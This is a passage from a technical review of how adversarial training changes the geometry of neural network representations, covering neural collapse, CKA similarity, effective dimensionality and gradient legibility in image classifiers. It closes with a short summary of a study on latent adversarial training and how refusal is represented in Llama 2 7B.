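With fewer than $2n$ classes, more than one arrangement is possible. Six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron and an antipodal pair, or two triangles in perpendicular planes. Alcala and colleagues prove that which of these has the lower loss depends on the softmax temperature, a number by which the network divides its scores. The tetrahedron and pair have the lower loss at low temperatures, and the triangles do at high temperatures. A change in training that acted like a change in temperature could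 therefore create or remove antipodal pairs without changing the number of classes.

These theorems treat each image's final activation as a free variable that can be any vector of length one. Real networks have to compute the activations from pixels, which may be why Stevinson and colleagues' five-dimensional classifiers didn't form pairs. Because the theorems leave out this computation, they also can't describe how an activation changes when someone perturbs the image.

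### The simplex under attack and after adversarial training

Su, Zhang and colleagues examined that question experimentally in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023). They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG and a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR, they trained for 400 epochs, long enough to fit the training images perfectly, with three runs per setting. Their main attack was ten-step PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and they repeated the experiments with $L_2$ attacks.

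The standard networks formed the expected simplex, which gives the class directions the greatest possible separation. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely disturbed the simplex, but PGD reduced the networks' accuracy to zero. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by true class, the simplex had disappeared. When they grouped them by predicted class, each group's mean pointed almost in the direction of that class's clean mean. The attacks had moved the activations from one corner of the simplex to near another.

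Su and colleagues then trained networks only on PGD examples, following Mądry and colleagues. These robust networks also formed a simplex, both for clean training images and for attacked ones. The angle between the clean and attacked mean of each class shrank to almost zero by the end of training, so the two simplices were the same. Attacked images were still more scattered around the corners than clean ones. The results were the same for training with $L_2$ attacks and on the other datasets.

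TRADES, another widely used method for training robust networks, didn't produce a simplex. It minimises the error on clean images plus a penalty, here weighted by 6, on the difference between the network's predictions for clean and attacked images. Both parts of the loss fell towards zero, but on CIFAR-10 the networks' measures of collapse were roughly ten times as far from the ideal as those of networks trained on PGD examples alone. Su and colleagues conclude that robust classification doesn't require neural collapse. Collapse isn't sufficient for robustness either, since standard networks collapse and are easy to fool.

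| Training | Simplex for clean training images | Simplex for attacked training images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No |
| PGD examples only | Yes | Yes, the same one |
| TRADES | No | No |

Su and colleagues find that both standard and PGD-trained networks approach the simplex, but they plot their measures over the course of training without tabulating the final angles, which doesn't establish that the two come equally close. The finding also applies only to training images. Test images don't collapse fully even in standard networks, and they collapse less in robust ones. With robust test accuracy below 40%, attacked test images don't form a simplex at all.

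Still, PGD training keeps the number of classes the same by design, and the class directions approach the same simplex as in a standard network. Adversarial training can therefore make a network much more robust without changing any of the quantities in the three claims about superposition, at least for these few features. It changes how far a perturbation of the pixels can move the final activation.

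Some evidence suggests that attacks do most of their damage in later layers. Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class mean in early layers of the standard networks and got about 40% right, compared with none at the output. But the attacks targeted the output, so an attack aimed at the early-layer classifier might well succeed more often.

### Choosing the angles deliberately

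Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, relate the angles to robustness by a bound. Suppose that final activations have length one and that an $L_\infty$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ moves them by at most $L\varepsilon$. If $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest angle between two class directions, the prediction can't change as long as

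$$\varepsilon < \frac{\sin(\theta_{\min}/2)}{L}.$$

The theorem as printed covers every image, but it can't hold for those whose activations lie close to a decision boundary, because a tiny push is enough to change their predicted class. The bound holds if the activation points exactly along its own class direction and all class directions have the same length, as they do after complete neural collapse (own derivation).

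For ten classes, $\sin(\theta_{\min}/2)$ is 0.31 in a decagon, 0.71 for five antipodal pairs and 0.75 in a simplex (own calculations). Moving from two dimensions to ten can therefore raise the guaranteed budget by a factor of 2.4 if $L$ stays the same, but moving from antipodal pairs to a simplex adds only 5%. Once a network's class directions form a simplex, only reducing $L$ can increase the bound, which is consistent with what Su and colleagues found after PGD training.

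Xian and colleagues study unbalanced data, in which some classes have up to 100 times as many training images as others. They argue that adversarial training on such data squeezes the directions of rare classes together, so the simplex that Su and colleagues saw may depend on balanced classes. Their method adds a penalty that pulls the class directions back towards a simplex. It also trains the network to keep the activations of attacked images near where images of the same class normally lie. They report higher accuracy under attack than earlier methods on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but that gain reflects both changes together.

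Other defences arrange the class centres in different ways. *3D-ANC* (2025) pushes them towards the equal angles of a simplex to protect networks that recognise three-dimensional point clouds. *CCAR* (2026) replaces the simplex with a block structure that keeps information from spreading across all dimensions. It argues that dimensions with almost no activity can absorb adversarial perturbations. Su and colleagues found that a near-perfect simplex gave standard networks no protection, and their results give reason to doubt that either arrangement is enough by itself.

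Wide layers are a poor test of whether adversarial training favours antipodal pairs, because ten classes with enough dimensions have a single best arrangement, which contains no such pairs. The five-dimensional bottleneck of Stevinson and colleagues would be a better test. Standard training leaves its ten class directions with a mean absolute cosine of around 0.2. If adversarial training moved them towards five antipodal pairs, that average would fall towards 0.11, and five of the 45 cosines would approach −1.

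## Comparing whole representations of robust and standard networks

One way to compare two networks without an SAE or class labels is to feed both the same $N$ inputs and compare all the activations of a layer at once. A layer with $n$ dimensions gives an $N$ by $n$ matrix $R$ with one activation vector per row, and subtracting each column's mean centres it. Researchers have used such matrices to measure how closely robust networks resemble each other or standard networks, and how many dimensions their activations fill.

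### Centred kernel alignment

The most popular similarity score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA),

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R'^\top R\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F\,\|R'^\top R'\|_F}.$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1, and the two layers may have different widths. For each layer, the $N$ by $N$ table $RR^\top$ contains the inner product between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. CKA is also the cosine between the two networks' tables when each is written out as one long vector, so two layers score high if the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both. Rotating or rescaling either layer's activations does not change the score.

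For the hidden layer $h = Wx$ of the toy model, with independent features of equal variance, CKA reduces to the cosine between the two Gram matrices $W^\top W$ and $W'^\top W'$. It resembles the matched correlation of Stevinson and colleagues, but it includes the diagonal, which is the same in all models that represent the same features at length one. The shared diagonal makes CKA high even for unrelated models. If two models spread the same $m$ features evenly over $n$ dimensions in unrelated ways, their CKA is about $n/m$, which is 0.5 for 40 features in 20 dimensions, 0.67 for 30 features, and 1 when every feature has its own dimension (own derivation). Networks that drop the same features therefore get a higher CKA, even if the overlaps among their remaining features are unrelated.

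CKA also gives most weight to directions of high variance. Suppose two networks share one direction that accounts for half the variance in each, and the other half is spread evenly over 100 directions that are unrelated between the networks. Their CKA is still 0.99 (own calculation).

### Do robust networks converge?

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) argued in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that CKA overstates similarity for another reason. In a blog post, *a better index of similarity*, Haydn Jones explains it with two imaginary neurons in different networks, one that detects cat ears and one that detects cat tails. Because most photographs of cats contain both, the neurons' activations correlate strongly, and CKA rates the networks as similar although they rely on different features.

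Their remedy was to rebuild the images so that they contain only what one network uses. Starting from a seed image $s$ of another class, gradient descent changes the pixels until the network's activation matches that of a target image $x$:

$$\min_s \|f(s) - f(x)\|_2.$$

If the seed is a toucan and the target a cat, inverting a network that detects only tails should produce a toucan with a cat's tail. A network that detects ears instead won't respond to that tail. Across nine ImageNet architectures, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary images and much lower on inverted images, but similarity between architectures rose as the networks became more robust. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust training pushes different architectures towards a shared set of representations.

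At about the same time, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) proposed the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They compared two ResNets and two VGGs on CIFAR-10 and also found that adversarial training made the representations of different architectures more similar. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) reported the same trend using a variant of CKA that needs no inverted images.

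Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested how general the result is. They used seven convolutional architectures on the full ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, and four on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They trained the networks with $L_2$ budgets from 0 to 3 (up to 1 on CIFAR-10) and compared only networks with the same budget and training data. In addition to CKA they used three other measures:

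- Orthogonal Procrustes, the distance that remains after rotating one set of activations onto the other as well as possible.
- Jaccard similarity, the overlap between an image's ten nearest neighbours in one network and its ten nearest in the other.
- Representation topology divergence, which compares the topology of the two sets of points.

On the full ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness on all four measures. On the other two datasets, similarity on ordinary images showed no consistent trend, and only the Jaccard score had a significant rank correlation with robustness. Networks trained on the 100-class subset were already similar without adversarial training, while those trained on CIFAR-10 were not similar at any budget. Uneven training may contribute to the CIFAR-10 result, because accuracy on clean images at the largest budget ranged from 57% to 86% across architectures, compared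 with 81% to 94% for the standard networks.

With inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. This result is hard to interpret because robustness itself makes the rise likely. In a standard network, a tiny change to the seed can match the target's activation, so the inverted image is in effect an adversarial example for that network. Other networks will respond in the same way only if the attack transfers to them. In a robust network, the same match requires a visible change, such as the addition of a cat's tail, which most networks can detect. Two robust networks could therefore score higher than two standard ones without arranging their features more similarly.

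Klabunde and colleagues also found that, as the budget grew, two robust networks assigned the same class to fewer ordinary images, although their activations on ImageNet became more alike. The disagreement seems to arise in the last layer. When the researchers replaced the class directions of the most robust ImageNet networks with newly trained ones, agreement rose above that of the standard networks, even though the new classifiers were less accurate. They suspect that the original classifiers had not fully converged.

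The baseline of $n/m$ suggests one possible reason for the rise in CKA on ImageNet. If these networks are short of capacity, as suggested in the section on sparse autoencoders, adversarial training may make them drop many of the same fragile features. CKA would then increase even if the remaining overlaps did not align. Counting the features in those same networks or comparing the overlaps of the features they share would test this.

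### Robust and standard networks compared directly

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used CKA to compare robust and standard networks in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and ResNet-50s on two small subsets of ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The activations of robust and standard networks of the same architecture had very low similarity on clean images.

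Cianfarani and colleagues also compared the layers within each network. In standard networks, neighbouring layers form blocks, and the layers in a block resemble each other but few layers outside it. As the perturbation budget used in training grew, these blocks became less distinct and layers far apart became more similar. Making the network narrower had much the same effect, which they interpret as a sign that a larger budget leaves the network with less capacity relative to its task. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found the same increase in similarity between layers in networks trained by several other methods.

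The blocks are a poor guide to geometry, however. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced them to a few images that produce unusually large activations. When they left these images out, the blocks disappeared. So the blocks could disappear in robust networks simply because a handful of images no longer produce such large activations. The frame-based variant of CKA gives the opposite result for layers within one network, where adversarial training makes them more different from each other by that measure.

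In standard networks, CKA between clean and attacked images stayed high in the early layers, up to a third of the way through the network on the ImageNet subsets, and fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In robust networks, it stayed high throughout. This confirms that adversarial training limits how far attacks move activations, but the result would be the same whether the network had reduced overlap between features or stopped using fragile ones.

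Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, compared networks by stitching them together instead of computing a similarity score. They froze the early layers of one ResNet-18 and the late layers of another, joined them with a trainable affine map, and measured how well the combined network classified CIFAR-10. Robust and standard networks could be joined at any layer with little loss of clean accuracy. Two robust networks could also be joined without losing robust accuracy if the map was trained on adversarial examples, but a robust and a standard network mostly could not. The clearest exception was when the standard network supplied only the last few layers, where Balogh and Jelasity think the activations are already clustered by class.

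Successful stitching doesn't imply that two networks have similar angles between their features, because an affine map can change those angles. With two features in two dimensions, for example, it can turn directions 30 degrees apart into perpendicular ones. In a control experiment that bears more directly on geometry, Balogh and Jelasity cut a robust network in two, inserted an affine map between the halves and trained only that map for clean accuracy. Clean accuracy rose at almost every layer, but robust accuracy could fall sharply. The map can only reweight, mix or remove features that the front half computed, so changing how features are passed from one layer to the next is enough to lose much of a network's robustness. The map might reduce robustness by adding interference or by amplifying fragile features that the robust network had kept small.

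### How many dimensions the activations fill

The covariance matrix $\Sigma = R^\top R / N$ describes how the activations spread out. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$, known as the spectrum, are the variances along perpendicular axes. The participation ratio turns them into an effective number of dimensions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

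It equals $n$ if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction holds everything. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, is the exponential of an entropy,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l},$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix. This is the formula that Bereska and colleagues use for effective features, applied to perpendicular axes instead of dictionary entries. Values of the two measures aren't interchangeable. If four directions hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the variance, the participation ratio is 1.9 and the effective rank of the activation matrix is 3.6 (own calculation).

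None of these quantities determines how the features are arranged. Four independent features with equal variance $v$ in a plane can form two antipodal pairs at right angles or lie 45 degrees apart. In both cases $WW^\top = 2I$, so the covariance is $2v\,I$ and the participation ratio is 2. Two such features on perpendicular axes also give a participation ratio of 2, so the spectrum can't show whether the layer is in superposition. CKA does depend on which features overlap, but different changes in arrangement can give the same value. It is 0.5 between two models that both use antipodal pairs but with different partners, and also between a model with antipodal pairs and one with directions 45 degrees apart, if the partners in the first model are perpendicular in the second (own calculations).

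A drop in dimensionality can mean that a network represents fewer features or that it packs the same number more tightly. Suppose a layer's 40 features fill 20 dimensions evenly, and adversarial training reduces the participation ratio to 15. The network may have kept only 30 features, still at two per dimension, or it may have kept all 40, at about 2.7 per dimension.

### Dimensionality and robustness

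Early work mostly measured weight matrices. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarial fine-tuning lowered the effective rank of some weight matrices in small networks. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) then tested whether low rank helps by pushing the rank of the weights down or up during the late epochs of adversarial training. The higher-rank networks had better robust accuracy than both the low-rank networks and ordinary adversarially trained ones, so low rank may accompany adversarial training without being the reason it works. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) also associates high effective rank with resistance to noise, and describes the relationship between rank and robustness as dependent on context.

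*Complexity Matters* (2024) found that adversarial training methods lowered effective dimensionality by 23% to 30% on average in two kinds of residual network. Models with lower values tended to be more robust. Effective dimensionality here measures the complexity of a whole model, so it can't be compared with the participation ratio of a layer's activations.

To make networks robust, *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) forces activations into fewer dimensions, whereas *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) spreads them over more. The second paper builds on a study of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, in which the eigenvalue spectrum of the responses followed a power law, with the $k$th eigenvalue roughly proportional to $1/k$. According to the theory behind that study, the eigenvalues must decay faster than $k^{-(1+2/d)}$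 for the responses to change smoothly with inputs that vary along $d$ dimensions.

Nassar and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with a penalty that pulled the $k$th eigenvalue towards $1/k$ for $k \geq 10$. In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty greatly increased the number of dimensions needed to explain 90% of the variance. It also made the network significantly more robust to FGSM and PGD, even without training on adversarial examples. The network was still far less robust than networks with the best defences.

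The evidence so far supports no simple rule that more or fewer dimensions make a network robust. When Nassar and colleagues forced the middle layer of a deeper, fully connected network to have equal variance in all directions, which raises its effective dimensionality, the network became more fragile. Restoring the $1/k$ spectrum in the last hidden layer did not repair it. A simple reason is that equalising the variances magnifies directions with little variance. A direction with a hundredth of the usual standard deviation has to be stretched a hundredfold, which also stretches any perturbation along it (own calculation). *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) similarly attributes the weak robustness of ordinary training to a spectrum whose tail decays more slowly than that of a local learning method.

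The directions of the axes matter as well as their variances, as Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*. They used the activations of a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to predict recordings from the primary visual cortex. The prediction error depends on the eigenvalues of $RR^\top$ and on how well its eigenvectors, which are patterns across images, match the recordings. They could therefore calculate the error for one network's eigenvalues combined with the other's eigenvectors. Using the robust network's eigenvectors lowered the error at all depths. In the first half of the network, swapping the eigenvalues hardly changed the error. For this task, adversarial training mainly changed which differences between images the activations emphasise, a change that neither the participation ratio nor effective rank can detect.

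*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) compares models by the input changes they are most sensitive to. Models that predicted brain activity equally well were often sensitive to almost unrelated changes. Robust models overlapped more with each other in the changes they were sensitive to, but only modestly with standard models.

### Legible reconstructions and gradients

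Some differences between robust and standard networks are visible in images derived from them. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The gradients looked like noise for standard networks but traced edges and other recognisable parts of the object for robust ones. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) started from an image's activation vector and searched for other images that produce it. The images they found resembled the original for robust networks but not for standard ones.

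The inverted images of Klabunde and colleagues show the same contrast. For standard networks, the changed seed looks almost exactly like the original seed. For robust networks, it contains visible parts of the target, such as a fish's fins and texture, but not the dark background. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2022) uses this property to build an image generator on top of a robust classifier.

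Part of the contrast follows directly from robustness itself. If a change of length $\varepsilon$ in the pixels moves the activation by at most $L\varepsilon$, then moving the activation by a distance $\Delta$ takes a pixel change of at least $\Delta/L$. A small $L$ therefore forces any reconstruction to differ visibly from the seed (own derivation). This doesn't explain why the difference looks like a fish, so the legibility of the reconstruction needs a further explanation.

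Superposition could make a network's gradients hard to interpret even when the features it reads are legible. Suppose a network reads one legible feature whose direction has an inner product of +0.3 or −0.3 with the directions of 100 other features, and that all these features respond to perpendicular pixel patterns of equal strength. The gradient of the readout then mixes all 101 patterns, and the legible feature's pattern accounts for only 10% of the gradient's squared length. Without the overlap, the gradient would contain only that pattern.

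But the fragile-feature account gives exactly the same picture. If all 101 directions are perpendicular and the network uses the 100 noise-like features with weights of +0.3 or −0.3, the legible pattern again makes up 10% of the squared length. Dropping those features also cleans the gradient, even though there was no overlap to remove (own calculations). On this account, non-robust and illegible features are largely the same, so a network that stops using the non-robust ones also largely stops using the illegible ones.

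A third explanation is that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that favours simpler functions. Smoother, more interpretable gradients might then be a side effect that doesn't depend on superposition or on any particular type of feature. Penalising gradients that are hard to interpret also tends to make networks more robust, which is consistent with all three explanations.

Huang and colleagues (2022) found that deep, narrow networks can be more robust than shallow, wide ones with a similar number of parameters. Some researchers have used this as an argument against superposition, because if narrow layers have to pack more information into each neuron, superposition should make these networks more fragile. The argument assumes that both shapes need to carry the same features in each layer. A deeper network could spread its features over more layers, so its width alone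 does not show how crowded the features are.

Separating the explanations would require knowing which features contribute to the noisy part of a standard network's gradient. If the network uses these features to predict the class on clean images, they are non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. If they contribute only because their directions overlap with the direction of a feature the network uses, the noise is interference.

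### Refusal in a language model

Evidence from language models is sparse and concerns a particular behaviour rather than the whole representation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) studies three versions of the chat model Llama 2 7B. The first had only its original safety training. The second also received adversarial training that perturbs the vectors representing the input words. The third received latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations inside the network, here at the fourth layer.

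One study took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and computed the difference between each pair's activation vectors at the last token in the fourteenth of 32 layers. A singular value decomposition then showed how many directions are needed to describe these differences.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Largest component | Second component | Upper limit on participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
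| Original safety training | 49% | 5% | 4.1 |
| Adversarial training on word vectors | 44% | 5% | 5.2 |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 3.0 |

(The last column is this report's own calculation from the two shares.)

After latent adversarial training, two directions held about 74% of the variance in the differences, compared with 54% in the original model. Abbas and colleagues had expected the perturbations to spread the differences across more directions. Most of the increase came from the second component, so the training mainly made the second direction more important. Adversarial training on the word vectors reduced the largest component's share of the variance, so perturbing a model during training does not always concentrate its representation.

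The study covers only one model. The harmful and harmless instructions come from two different collections, so the differences also reflect topic and style. Singular vectors are always perpendicular, so the two leading directions could correspond to two separate features or to several overlapping features that lie close to the same plane. The more concentrated variance in Elimadi's adversarially trained GPT-2 is ambiguous in the same way.
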